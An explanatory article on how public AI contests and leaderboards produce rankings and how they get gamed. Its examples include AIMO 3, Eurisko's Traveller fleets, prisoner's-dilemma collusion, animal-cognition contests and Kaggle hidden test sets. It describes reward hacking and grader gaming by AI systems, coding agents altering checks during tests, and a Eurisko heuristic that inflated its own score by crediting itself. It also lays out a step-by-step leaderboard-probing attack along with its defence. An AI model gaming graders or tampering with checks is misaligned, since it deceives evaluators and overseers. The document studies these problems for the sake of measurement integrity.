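# Public AI Competitions and Leaderboards, and How They Are Gamed

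## How a public AI contest produces a ranking

In a public AI competition, an organiser sets a task, invites outsiders to submit AI systems or their outputs, and ranks the entries by score. The organiser publishes the ranking in a table called a leaderboard and updates it as new entries arrive. Some contests run for a few months and end with a prize, while others have no end date. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method, and its leaderboard can stay open for years while companies add each new model. Developers, buyers and officials read these tables as evidence of which systems are best, so a high place is worth money and attention. People therefore look for ways to reach one that the organisers never intended, and more recently AI systems have begun to find such ways themselves.

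### One contest from start to finish

The third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3), which finished in 2026 on the contest website Kaggle, followed the usual stages. The task was to solve 50 problems, the hardest at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's strongest school pupils. Every answer was a whole number from 0 to 99,999, according to a participant's account, *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026).

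Each entrant (a person, team or company taking part) submitted a program rather than a list of answers. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) describes one such entry. It ran on Kaggle's equipment with a single H100, a data-centre processor, and had five hours to complete the whole problem set. The program used gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI lets anyone download. It made eight attempts at each problem in parallel and submitted the answer that won a weighted vote.

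A harness is the software that gives a model or an entry its tasks and tools and collects its answers. The AIMO 3 harness presented the problems one at a time in random order, so a program had to decide how long to spend on one problem before it had seen the next. A grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, then turns an entry's output into a score. In AIMO 3, the grader only had to compare two whole numbers. A blind guess had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, but the grader didn't check the reasoning, so a correct number reached by a bad argument still received the full mark.

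Essays, long reports and much computer code have no single right answer, so organisers often have a language model grade them against a rubric, a written list of what a response must contain at each level of marks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to check the model's marks against human marks on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body that joins nine countries and the European Union.

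While a Kaggle contest is open, Kaggle soon returns a score and a position for each submission. Packt, the publisher of a handbook for Kaggle entrants, calls that position "only roughly indicative", because it reflects only the public part of the test. The final ranking comes from a hidden part. In Kaggle's ordinary contests, entrants receive all the test inputs but don't know which belong to the hidden part. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* describes a stricter form, the code competition, in which Kaggle also withholds the inputs and substitutes the real ones only when the submitted program runs. The final score can be higher or lower than the public one. According to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*, the winning team in the previous AIMO contest saw little improvement on the public problems during the last days, then came first on the unseen ones with 34 out of 50.

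Before the deadline, an entrant on Kaggle chooses a few submissions, usually two, for the final evaluation. In AIMO 3, the rankings changed heavily in that evaluation. The organisers had offered $1.5 million for a score of 47, but nobody reached it. According to *The Progress Prize*, the page by the sponsor XTX Markets for the first contest of the series in 2024, the top five teams on the hidden problems shared $253,952. The rest of the fund, which totalled about $1 million, was reserved for the first team to score 47 on both the public and the hidden problems. To collect a prize, a team had to publish its code, method, data and model parameters.

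### Why organisers open contests, and what a rank is taken to prove

An open contest gives an organiser hundreds of attempts instead of one hired team's ideas, and the organiser pays only for the few that work. PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024) reports that the 2024 contest drew 1,401 participants in 1,161 teams. The winners received $131,072. It was the first Kaggle competition for 392 of the participants, and 32 of them finished in the top 100. The organiser would probably not have known to hire them. Entries are also easy to compare, since everyone faces the same problems on the same hardware with the same grader. A large prize and a public leaderboard also bring publicity to both the winner and the sponsor's cause.

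Winning shows less than the publicity suggests. A score is the number of these items that one entry got right on one occasion. Calling the winner "best at mathematics" assumes that the items represent that skill. Testers call the intended skill the construct, and a test that really measures it has construct validity. The label also assumes external validity, meaning that results under test conditions carry over to ordinary use. In figures from the AIMO 3 hosts that Nitarach cites, gpt-oss-120b beat a smaller model, Nemotron-Cascade-2-30B-A3B, however many attempts each model had, although the smaller model was claimed to have reached gold-medal performance at the 2025 Olympiad. Even though both tests were olympiad mathematics, success on one did not settle which model would do better on the other.

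### Better work, a better fit, or a hole in the grader

Suppose a contest asks for programs that repair faulty software, and the grader runs a set of checks on each repair. One entrant writes a program that repairs more faults of every kind. Another notices that all the test faults come from three well-known code libraries and tailors a program to them. A third entrant's program deletes the checks it would have failed. All three climb the leaderboard, but the first has done the task better, the second has fitted a program to the particular test, and the third has exploited the grader.

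The disputed cases lie between fitting the test and exploiting the grader, because an organiser's rules never list everything the organiser has in mind. For example, a program asked to repair software might search the internet and find the published repair. A working programmer would do the same, and the entrant has broken no rules if internet access is allowed, but the organiser has learned nothing about skill at repair.

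*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says a model cheats when it undermines a measurement by exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it. A companion page from NIST, the standards institute to which CAISI belongs, adds that whether a model cheated depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the prompt contained a rule or what the model understood. The page also says that loopholes unfairly penalise models that keep to the spirit of the instructions.

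This seems right for measurement, because a score that came through a loophole misleads readers whether or not anyone is to blame. It works less well as a rule for awarding prizes, because entrants can obey only what the organiser wrote down, and the organiser's intent often becomes clear only after the result. Applied strictly, it would also condemn much ordinary preparation. CAISI itself decides benchmark by benchmark, using a rubric of known cheating risks, examples of what to include and exclude, and a separate flag for an "unintended solution". For the same reason, it helps to have a neutral term, unintended strategy, for a way of scoring well that the organisers did not have in mind, whether or not the rules forbid it.

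### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart described how central banks had set targets for monetary statistics that moved with inflation. In most cases the relationship broke down once the banks targeted the statistics, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts. Goodhart's law is usually quoted in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

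On a leaderboard, the law takes effect through a change in the entries. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes the process. Researchers examine some existing systems and find that a score agrees well with the quality they care about. A leaderboard then ranks systems by that score alone, and developers build new systems to raise it. The new systems no longer resemble the ones the researchers examined, so the earlier finding is no longer good evidence that the score reflects quality, even though the test is unchanged. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) names three ways this happens to AI benchmarks: training on data that includes the test items, tuning to the tastes of the people who rate the answers, and selective reporting, which means running many variants or trials and publishing only the best result.

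The harm from ranking entries by score depends on the kind of error in the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the discrepancy between a measure and the true goal. Under their weak form of the law, optimizing the measure further stops helping the goal, and under the strong form it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If these are rare enough, the entry with the top score is usually a good entry too. If they are more common, harder selection on the score increasingly favors the entries with the largest discrepancies. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent, and find that this does not change the nature of the effect when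 both have light tails.

Theorems about the tails of distributions apply only loosely to leaderboards, because a percentage score cannot exceed 100. They still suggest why a single flaw in a grader can ruin a ranking that years of mild tuning had only made less precise. Tuning to the test's format adds a few points, but a grader that gives full marks to empty answers can give the worst entry a perfect score and first place.

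### How much of a lead is luck

Even an honest contest with a sound grader produces some of its order by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If each answer is simply right or wrong, and an entry gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

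An entry that solves 70% of 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 61% to 79%. If a rival scores 73%, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 6.4 points, assuming the scores are independent. The 95% confidence interval for the rival's lead then runs from about 15 points ahead to 9 points behind, so the 3-point lead doesn't establish which entry is better.

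The comparison is more precise when both entries answer the same questions and their scores are compared question by question, because some questions are hard for everyone and that shared difficulty cancels out. If the correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.5, the error falls to about 4.5 points, which is still larger than the 3-point lead. For that lead to be significant at the usual 5% level, the contest would need roughly 870 tasks with this paired method, or about 1,700 without it.

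Large tests reduce the problem but do not remove it. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a published table of nine language models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 14,042 questions. After correcting for the 36 possible comparisons between pairs of models, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not statistically significant. Three is an upper limit, because Chandrahas had only total scores and could not compare the models' answers question by question.

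The choice of questions is one source of luck, and the entry's own behaviour is another, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Nitarach submitted one unchanged entry to AIMO 3 in 21 runs, and its scores ranged from 34 to 42 out of 50, with an average of 39.3. Nitarach put the chance of scoring 42 or better at 5.6% for each run. Over the 42 submissions he made in all, that gives about a 90% chance of seeing such a score at least once. Having many entrants also raises the top score by chance. If 1,000 entrants each had a true success rate of 70% on 100 tasks, and their results varied independently, the best score would be about 84%.

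### The parts that can fail

The test items can cause problems. The answer key may contain errors, or the test may be so easy that all the strong entries score near the top. Test questions or answers may also be in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. This is called contamination, and it can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory or search. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk, but each score returned still reveals some information about the hidden test set. With enough scores, an entrant can fit an entry to that particular set of items, which is called adaptive overfitting.

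Reward hacking is when an AI system exploits a flaw in the grader to get a high score without doing the task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a program trains a model by rewarding its successful outputs. If the program has a flaw, it also rewards outputs that exploit the flaw. Hamin and Edelman call the same behaviour during a test "grader gaming", and distinguish it from "solution contamination", where the model gains access to the answer.

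The reported score also depends on how solved problems are counted. According to the hosts' figures, cited by Nitarach, gpt-oss-120b scores about 45.5 out of 50 on the hidden AIMO 3 problems if a problem counts as solved when any of 20 attempts is right, and about 49 with 100 attempts. As a contest entry, limited to one final answer per problem, the same model averaged 39.3 on the leaderboard. All three numbers can be correct, but a reader who sees only one can't tell how much the counting rule raised it.

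Test conditions also affect scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists prompt wording, how much reasoning a model may do, the model's safeguards and the company that hosts it, since different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Nitarach cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic in which changing only the set-up of the computing equipment shifted scores on a programming benchmark by about 6 percentage points, twice the lead in the example above.

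Finally, the ranking rule decides which of an entrant's results count. According to DrivenData's *Increase submissions limit*, the hidden leaderboard in one contest on that platform automatically used each entrant's best submission. In DrivenData's *Will there be a hidden private test set*, an entrant objected that such a rule lets people improve their chances by resubmitting the same program with a different random seed. Nakago similarly complains that because only the very top places in AIMO 3 won prizes, a program that gambled on hard problems, with a lower average score and a wider spread, had a better chance of winning one than a steadier program with a higher average. He proposes showing all the problems at the start, which would take much of the luck out of managing time.

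The entrant, the developer and the AI system can each affect different parts of this process. The entrant decides what to submit and how often, and can study the feedback. The developer, the company that trained the model, controls the training data and chooses which variants and results the public sees. On many benchmark leaderboards, the developer is also the entrant. The AI system can act too if the harness gives it tools. This matters most with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human help. A coding agent may look up an answer or alter a check during a test without the entrant telling it to.

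## Game tournaments and the AI Olympics contests

AIMO 3 set every program the same problems, so one entrant's answers didn't affect another's score. In a game tournament, the entries play one another, and the results depend on the game's rules and on who else has entered. Entrants have exploited both. In the best-known case, from 1981, a program helped design a fleet of imaginary spaceships.

### Eurisko's fleets

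Trillion Credit Squadron was a war game based on the science-fiction role-playing game Traveller. Its publisher, Game Designers' Workshop, ran tournaments in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to about 100 ships. To design a ship, a player chose about fifty quantities, such as armour, engines, fuel and weapons, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Fleets then fought one-on-one. The July 1981 tournament in San Mateo, California, had six single-elimination rounds.

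Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford University, entered a fleet he had designed with a program called Eurisko. Eurisko used heuristics, rules of thumb about what to try next, and could rewrite them and add new ones. According to his 1983 paper, *EURISKO*, Lenat first typed in 146 concepts from the game and a reasonable starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed some feature of the fleet, threw out illegal designs and simulated a battle between the new fleet and an older one. It then compared the two fleets and proposed several general rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. If more than one rule agreed with the earlier battles, it built more fleets that obeyed one rule and broke the others. The surviving rules guided the next round of changes.

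Eurisko gave each kind of weapon a worth between 0 and 1000, and energy guns began at 500. Dozens of simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. Almost every later design had that much armour, so ships with energy guns kept losing, and the guns' worth fell to 100.

After every twelve hours or so of machine time, Lenat read the results, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win 60% to himself and 40% to the program, and said neither could have won alone.

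The finished fleet had 96 ships, 75 of which were of one slow, heavily armoured type with many small missile weapons. Most rivals brought about 20 fast, lightly armoured ships, each built around one enormous gun. The publisher's designers had modelled the game on a computer and also concluded that about 20 giant ships were best.

In the battle that Lenat describes as typical, his side lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5. Each enemy ship was far deadlier, but guns that could destroy any ship with one shot were wasted on cheap ones. Lenat's losses were only 16% of his fleet, while the enemy lost 25% of its ships and began the second exchange with a quarter of its big guns gone. The second exchange reduced the fleets from 81 ships against 15 to 70 against 11, and after two more, 46 of Lenat's ships faced 1 enemy ship.

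The rules favoured this design in several ways. Doug Housman, who ran tournament games, listed the problems in a 1982 draft of rule changes, *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*. Missiles were free and weightless, and a launcher never ran out of them. The big guns were expensive, and enemy fire wore them down too quickly to justify the price. Designers also bought single batteries of weapons just to absorb hits, because the rules let a lone battery take several before it was destroyed. Lenat's ships carried a single laser for this purpose.

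Another loophole was in the rule for crew losses. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100 and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people each and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 on board, which was enough for the ship to fight as before.

The oddest part of Eurisko's fleet came from an accident in a simulation. One side had lost everything except a lifeboat, which was so small and agile that nothing could hit it, round after round. A fleet with such a boat could never lose completely. The rules also allowed repairs during a battle, so a losing player could send out the boat alone, repair the other ships behind it and start again. Eurisko's fleet included a ship that could destroy enemy lifeboats and was useless for almost anything else. In the final, Lenat explained the repair trick to his opponent, who did some calculations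 and surrendered.

For 1982 the organisers banned repairs, which made the unhittable boat nearly worthless, and changed other rules to counter the winning design. Lenat ran Eurisko again. Many of Eurisko's specific design rules were now useless, but one general rule still held: the best choice was usually close to an extreme but not at it. The new fleet, made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour, also won. Closing the old loopholes had changed which designs were strong, and the new tournament rules had other loopholes.

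Lenat wrote that most of Eurisko's discoveries concerned the fine structure of the rules and might have little use in real naval design. He saw no harm in that, since his goal was to win a tournament. Other players had borrowed their ideas from real warfare, so they had left many legal designs untried. In the terms used earlier, Eurisko found an unintended strategy that broke no rule, and its first place was good evidence of skill under these particular rules.

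Eurisko also exploited Lenat's own scoring, in an early case of reward hacking. Lenat noticed that one new heuristic had reached a worth of 999, nearly the maximum, and couldn't see what made it so useful. The heuristic was looking for valuable new conjectures and adding its own name to their list of discoverers. Because heuristics could alter any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard, Lenat had to prevent them from modifying a small part of the program.

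### How far the story rests on Lenat's word

Most information about the battles comes from Lenat, the winner. The journalist George Johnson interviewed him for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), but otherwise follows Lenat's paper closely. The paper is inconsistent about how long the battles lasted. Lenat calls the five-exchange battle the most common one in the tournament, but he also writes that his second opponent resigned without firing a shot and that later opponents gave up in the first or second exchange. If so, only the opening battle can have lasted five exchanges.

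He also overstated what Eurisko had won. His paper says that the 1981 win made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States. But according to a war-gaming blog, Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), there were three national tournaments that year, with three different winners and no play-off between them.

Housman's draft gives the story some independent support. He does not name Lenat, but he writes that armoured "Rocks", ships with cheap hulls made from hollowed-out asteroids, had won tournaments in 1981 with nuclear missiles, to many people's surprise. He also complains of ships that were impossible to hit and proposes abolishing repairs. But Hobby Pages calls the other two winning fleets of 1981 conventional, which is hard to reconcile with Housman's claim that Rocks won more than one tournament. The blog prints a full list of Lenat's 1981 fleet, whose classes add up to 96 ships,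 but its author could not find the 1982 fleet.

The claim that the organisers then shut Eurisko out also comes from Lenat. In the 1983 paper he was looking forward to that year's tournament. A year later he told Johnson that the organisers had "basically asked us not to compete again" and had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won. He also said that they had published the final rules for 1982 only about a week before play. That may be true, but a copy of Housman's draft was in Lenat's computer files by 4 February 1982, five months before the tournament.

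It is unclear how much Eurisko contributed to Lenat's win. A similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981. Johnson describes Eurisko's opponents as human, so at least one person had apparently found much of the same weakness in the rules without the program. Lenat may also have been the only entrant who had run weeks of simulated battles, and a much simpler search program might have done as well with that advantage.

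Researchers can now test how much of the winning design Eurisko could find alone, by running it from the original starting fleet with nobody weeding out heuristics each morning. In 2023 a programmer who writes as White_Flame found Eurisko's code and Lenat's Traveller files in a public archive of Stanford's old computers. Lenat had said he kept no copies, and the archive had password-protected the files until his death. According to White_Flame's *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, another user has since run Eurisko with almost no changes.

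### Sixty entries from one team

The prisoner's dilemma has far simpler rules than Traveller, and in 2004 a team won a tournament in it through its choice of other programs to enter alongside the winning one. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other player 0. On any single move a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors score less than two cooperators. In a tournament each pair of programs plays many moves, so a program can respond to what its opponent did earlier.

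The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two famous tournaments of this kind around 1980. The winner of both was tit for tat, a program that cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move. The 2004 tournament, which marked the anniversary of that work, had 223 entries, each of which played all the others. Teams could submit as many programs as they liked, and a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60.

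The Southampton programs opened each game with a set pattern of five to ten moves to recognise one another. After that, the helper program cooperated on every move while the favoured program defected, so the favoured program scored 5 points a move and the helper scored none. The helpers defected continually against outsiders to keep the outsiders' scores down. Southampton took the first three places, and many of its other programs finished near the bottom.

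The arithmetic is short. Suppose a share h of a favoured program's opponents are helpers, and it averages x points a move against everyone else. Leaving out the recognition moves, its overall average is

A = 5h + x(1 − h)

If the favoured program cooperates successfully with the outsiders, x is 3 and its average is 3 + 2h. An outsider that also cooperates successfully gets 3 from other outsiders but only 1 from the helpers, which defect against it, so its average is about 3 − 2h. The favoured program therefore leads by about 4h. If helpers make up a quarter of the field, it averages 3.5 and the outsider about 2.5. The recognition moves lower the favoured program's score only slightly. If ten moves out of 200 bring only 2 points each, its average against a helper falls from 5 to 4.85.

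Having helpers does not guarantee a win. If the favoured program defects against everyone, outsiders that retaliate will lower x to about 1. Its average is then 1 + 4h, which beats 3 − 2h only if helpers make up more than a third of the field. If they made up a quarter, it would average 2 and lose.

The scheme also lowers the team's combined score. A favoured program and its helper earn 5 points a move between them, whereas two cooperating programs would earn 6. The scheme works only because the table ranks each program separately and people look at the top. Ranking teams by their average score would have made the sacrifice pointless. The organisers' 2005 follow-up included a category with one entry per person. This rules out the simplest version of the scheme, but several people could still agree on a recognition pattern in advance.

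Even without collusion, the best strategy in such a tournament depends on the other entrants. Suppose ten programs each play 200 moves against every other program. One always defects, one plays tit for tat and eight always cooperate. The defector wins with 8,204 points, and tit for tat comes second with 4,999. If copies of tit for tat replace seven of the eight cooperators, the defector drops to last place with 2,632 points, and the tit-for-tat programs share first place with 4,999 each, the same score that earned second place before.

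Lenat found a related problem in his simulations, where fleet A sometimes beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Three such fleets cannot be ranked, but a knockout tournament still produces a winner, depending on who meets whom. Organisers can make rankings more informative by publishing the result of every pairing. Readers could then remove the helpers from the 2004 table and see who would have won without them.

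### The Animal-AI Olympics

An organiser can also avoid the problem by giving every entry the same tests. The Animal-AI Olympics did this in 2019, with tests drawn from experiments on animals. Imperial College London organised it with Cambridge University and its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and GoodAI, a research institute in Prague, supported it. Entrants submitted agents, in this case programs that move about in a simulated world. The contest received more than 60 entries, according to GoodAI's *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020).

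Before the contest, Matthew Crosby, one of the organisers, explained to IEEE Spectrum why psychologists' methods suited it. In one classic experiment, a researcher repeatedly hides food under cup A and lets an animal find it, then moves the food to cup B in full view. A chimpanzee goes straight to B, but many animals still go to A, because they have learned only where the food usually is. Only the move to cup B reveals whether an animal is following the food or repeating a habit. In another experiment, crows raise the water in a tube by dropping in stones, and learn to ignore pieces of cork, which float.

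The organisers sorted their tests into ten categories: food, preferences, obstacles, avoidance, spatial reasoning, generalisation, internal models, object permanence, numerosity and causal reasoning. Object permanence is the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, and numerosity is a sense of how many things there are.

Entrants knew the simulated world and all its objects, and had environments to train in. They did not see the tests, which used the objects in new ways. The organisers gave them only the name and a brief description of each category. While the contest was open, entrants could try their agents on a representative set of 300 problems, but the only feedback was a score for each category. An entrant could learn that an agent was weak at numerosity but not which problems it had failed, and so had little chance to write special rules for those problems.

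Category scores are less precise than overall scores. If the 300 problems were divided equally, each category had 30. By the formula given earlier, the score of an agent that passes half of them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 13 points, so a ten-point lead in a single category could easily be luck.

The overall winners were Trrrrr, Ironbar and Sirius, in that order. The organisers also gave category prizes and published results for each task. GoodAI reported no gaming. First place meant only that an agent had passed more of these tests than about 60 others, although the contest's name could be read as claiming more. Comparing an agent with a crow or a chimpanzee would require the animals' results on equivalent tasks. An agent may also pass a test for a simpler reason than the animal does. If food rolls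 behind a wall, for instance, an agent that always heads for the last place it saw food will often find it, whether or not it has anything like object permanence. Animal psychologists deal with this by adding variations on which the simple habit fails, and a hidden test set needs such variations too.

### AI-Olympics

A second series with a similar name went back to matches between entries. Jidi, a Chinese online platform for testing AI agents, ran eight AI-Olympics contests between 2021 and 2023, two of them with the committee of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). *AI-Olympics* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the games, in which each agent controls a disc that slides on a flat surface, bumps into things and sees only part of its surroundings. Moving uses energy, and an agent that runs out loses control of its disc.

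The AI Olympics contests drew on six games. In running, two agents race through a maze to a finish line. In wrestling, each tries to stay inside a border. Curling players take turns sending stones towards a target, billiards players pocket balls of their own colour, and table hockey and football players try to score goals. Some contests combined four or six games, and the agent that won most of them won the match.

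| Contest | Games | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2021 | Running | 145 |
| Spring 2022 | Curling | 103 |
| Summer 2022 | Four combined | 166 |
| IJCAI-ECAI 2022 | Four combined | 75 |
| Autumn 2022 | Wrestling | 103 |
| Winter 2022 | Table hockey | 89 |
| Spring 2023 | Billiards | 59 |
| IJCAI 2023 | Six combined | 58 |

Jidi paired entries by the Swiss system, used in chess, in which players with similar results so far meet each other. Entrants could follow a live ranking and watch replays of their rivals' matches. Wang and colleagues encouraged them to study the replays and design strategies that would work against many opponents. An entrant could also use the replays to target only the three or four agents at the top of the table, and beating them would also improve the entrant's ranking.

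Entrants told the organisers that they usually combined several methods. Many used reinforcement learning, often with image-recognition techniques to interpret the agent's visual input. Some started from recorded examples of good play, trained an agent against copies of itself, or moved from easy tasks to harder ones. Others wrote simple rule-based agents as additional training opponents.

The series was meant to test how agents cope with unfamiliar settings, and the running game offers the clearest evidence. It began with two maps, and each later round added two more, which the system then chose more often than the old ones. Agents moved better and finished more often on newly added maps as the contest went on. Wang and colleagues attribute this to entrants adding each new map to their training, which gave the agents a wider range of examples. They give no figures. Only an agent's first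 attempt on a map would show how it handled an unfamiliar one, but they do not separate first attempts from those made after entrants had been able to train on the map.

In the combined contests, the organisers shuffled the order of the games so that agents could not memorise it. Many agents identified which game they were playing and applied a strategy made for it. In curling, some stopped short of the line to look at the position, then backed up to make room for the throw. Wang and colleagues count this as the adaptive behaviour they had hoped for. An agent with six strategies and a way to tell which game it is playing has solved the combined task, but it may be no better prepared for a seventh game than an agent that plays only one.

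Some agents in the running game won by pushing the other disc into a wall or blocking its path at a bend. The organisers had designed the game so that agents could obstruct each other, so these tactics were part of the intended contest. Wang and colleagues reported no gaming.

### A decathlon for AI

Adams, Banavar and Campbell, three researchers at IBM, had foreseen the agent with a separate strategy for every game. In *I-athlon* (2016), they proposed a contest modelled on the Olympic decathlon, in which athletes compete in ten events and the highest total wins. They wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a judge holds a conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is human. They argued that entrants in that test had turned to deceiving the judges instead of building intelligent machines. One of their stated aims was to remove the opportunity for gaming as far as possible.

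They warned of a "switch system", a set of narrow programs joined by a switch that picks the right one for the current event. To prevent this, they proposed making each event require a few abilities at once. They suggested more than twenty abilities, including planning, translation, creativity and an understanding of everyday physics. Software would generate fresh tests for each event and mark them automatically. It would convert every result to a five-level scale, with the first four levels set by the results of human volunteers and the fifth reserved for performance beyond them. All the tests would run on one secure platform and be permanently recorded there.

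Fresh tests prevent entrants from memorising answers, but entrants can still study how the tests are generated. Adams and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to reproduce tests and run huge numbers of them in simulation. Running many simulations is useful for honest practice, but it is also how Eurisko found the loopholes in Traveller. In one proposed event, a program must put the shuffled frames of a video back in order. The event is meant to test understanding of the scene, but a program could do much of the task by placing the most similar frames side by side, without understanding what they show. The proposal allows for masking parts of the frames or adding noise, which would make this shortcut harder but might not eliminate it.

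Adding up the results of many events limits what one exploit can gain. If an entry averages level 3 across ten equally weighted events, a flaw that lifts it from level 3 to level 5 in one event raises its total only from 30 to 32. In a single-event contest, the same flaw would take it to the top of the scale. A total is also harder to game than the AI-Olympics rule, under which whoever wins the most games wins the match, because every neglected event in a decathlon lowers the total. Under the AI-Olympics rule, an entrant in a six-game contest could neglect two games completely and still win the match by winning the other four.

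More events also mean more graders that may be faulty. If each of ten graders independently has a 5% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An extra two points will decide first place whenever the leaders are less than two points apart. Adams and colleagues expected that some events should count for more than others, which could make the gain larger. The events also share a platform, so a flaw in the software that records the results could affect all ten at once.

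## Kaggle's hidden test sets and how entrants probe them

Adams and colleagues wanted a single secure platform to run and record every test. Kaggle, which listed 1,461 contests by 2019, is the closest existing platform to this. Entrants can probe the hidden answers using the scores Kaggle returns while a contest is open.

### One test set, two leaderboards

In an ordinary Kaggle contest, entrants receive training data labeled with the correct answers and submit predictions for the whole test set. Kaggle randomly selects part of the test set, often about 30% of the items, for public scoring. The public leaderboard shows each entrant's highest score on this part (*Kaggle Chronicles*, 2025). Scores on the rest, called the hidden or private part, make up a private leaderboard that stays closed until the deadline. Kaggle also limits how often an entrant may submit and rounds the scores, typically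 to five decimal places.

Tuning an entry to the public score can hurt its private ranking. In Kaggle's Higgs boson contest, which had close to 2,000 participants, Lubos Motl's team ranked first on the public leaderboard but eighth on the private one. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score.

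Some entrants may still want a public score they know is inflated. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) gives two possible motives. An inflated score at the top of the leaderboard may discourage rivals from making a final submission, and an entrant who works out the hidden public labels can use them as extra training data.

### Climbing the leaderboard with coin tosses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how an entrant could climb a public leaderboard without looking at the data at all. Suppose the public part has n items, each labelled 0 or 1. The attack has four steps:

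1. Fill k submissions with random 0s and 1s.
2. Submit them and read the k scores.
3. Discard every submission that got fewer than half the labels right.
4. For each item, take a majority vote of the remaining submissions, and submit the result.

A slightly stronger version flips the bad submissions instead of discarding them. Changing every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0 turns a score of 49.4% into 50.6%.

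The gain from the flipped version is easy to derive. A random submission gets half the labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). After flipping, every submission scores at least half, and its average lead over half is √(2/π) standard deviations, or about 0.4/√n. On any one item, each of the k votes is therefore correct with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n. The expected number of correct votes exceeds k/2 by 0.4k/√n, while its standard deviation is about √k/2. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.8√(k/n). If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the majority is correct with probability

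Φ(0.8√(k/n)) ≈ 1/2 + 0.32√(k/n)

The approximation on the right holds while k is small compared with n. With 500 submissions and 10,000 labels, half of them 0 and half 1, √(k/n) is about 0.22 and the final entry scores about 57% on the public part. It scores 50% on fresh data, because the votes contain no information about other labels. The original version, which discards about half the submissions, reaches about 55% on the public part.

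Combining the submissions helps much more than picking a lucky one. The best single submission out of 500 would score only about 51.5%. Making 500 submissions is realistic, since one team in Kaggle's two-year Heritage Health Prize made 671.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted for the public leaderboard. The attacker's public score kept improving with more submissions, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed close to half. The attacker didn't need to know which labels were public. Kaggle's rounding didn't stop the attack, because it needs scores accurate only to about 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 labels.

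Scoring on Kaggle's private part at the deadline would have exposed this entry. The attack is more dangerous on a benchmark with only one hidden test set, because the inflated score is final. An honest entrant can also do a mild form of this unintentionally, by trying many small changes and keeping those that raise the score.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, gives entrants less information. It compares each submission's score with the best score it has already reported to that team. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the team can't tell whether the submission was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

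The margin limits how much a team can learn. If it is one percentage point, the reported score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions the team makes. The attack above also has far fewer useful submissions to combine. Among 500 random submissions made one after another, only about seven on average beat all the earlier ones, and the margin reduces that number further. The attacker learns nothing about the rest, so has no reason to include them in the vote.

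Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions scored on n labels. The bound grows very slowly with k, rising by about 9% when the number of submissions on 10,000 labels goes from 500 to 50,000. Under ordinary scoring, 50,000 random submissions would let the attacker recover about 96% of the labels.

They also offered a version that calculates the margin automatically. It compares the new submission with the team's previous best item by item, and requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference. If two submissions to a 10,000-item test differ in correctness on a tenth of the items, the margin is about 0.3 percentage points, so even an entrant with a real improvement of 0.2 points would usually see no change in score.

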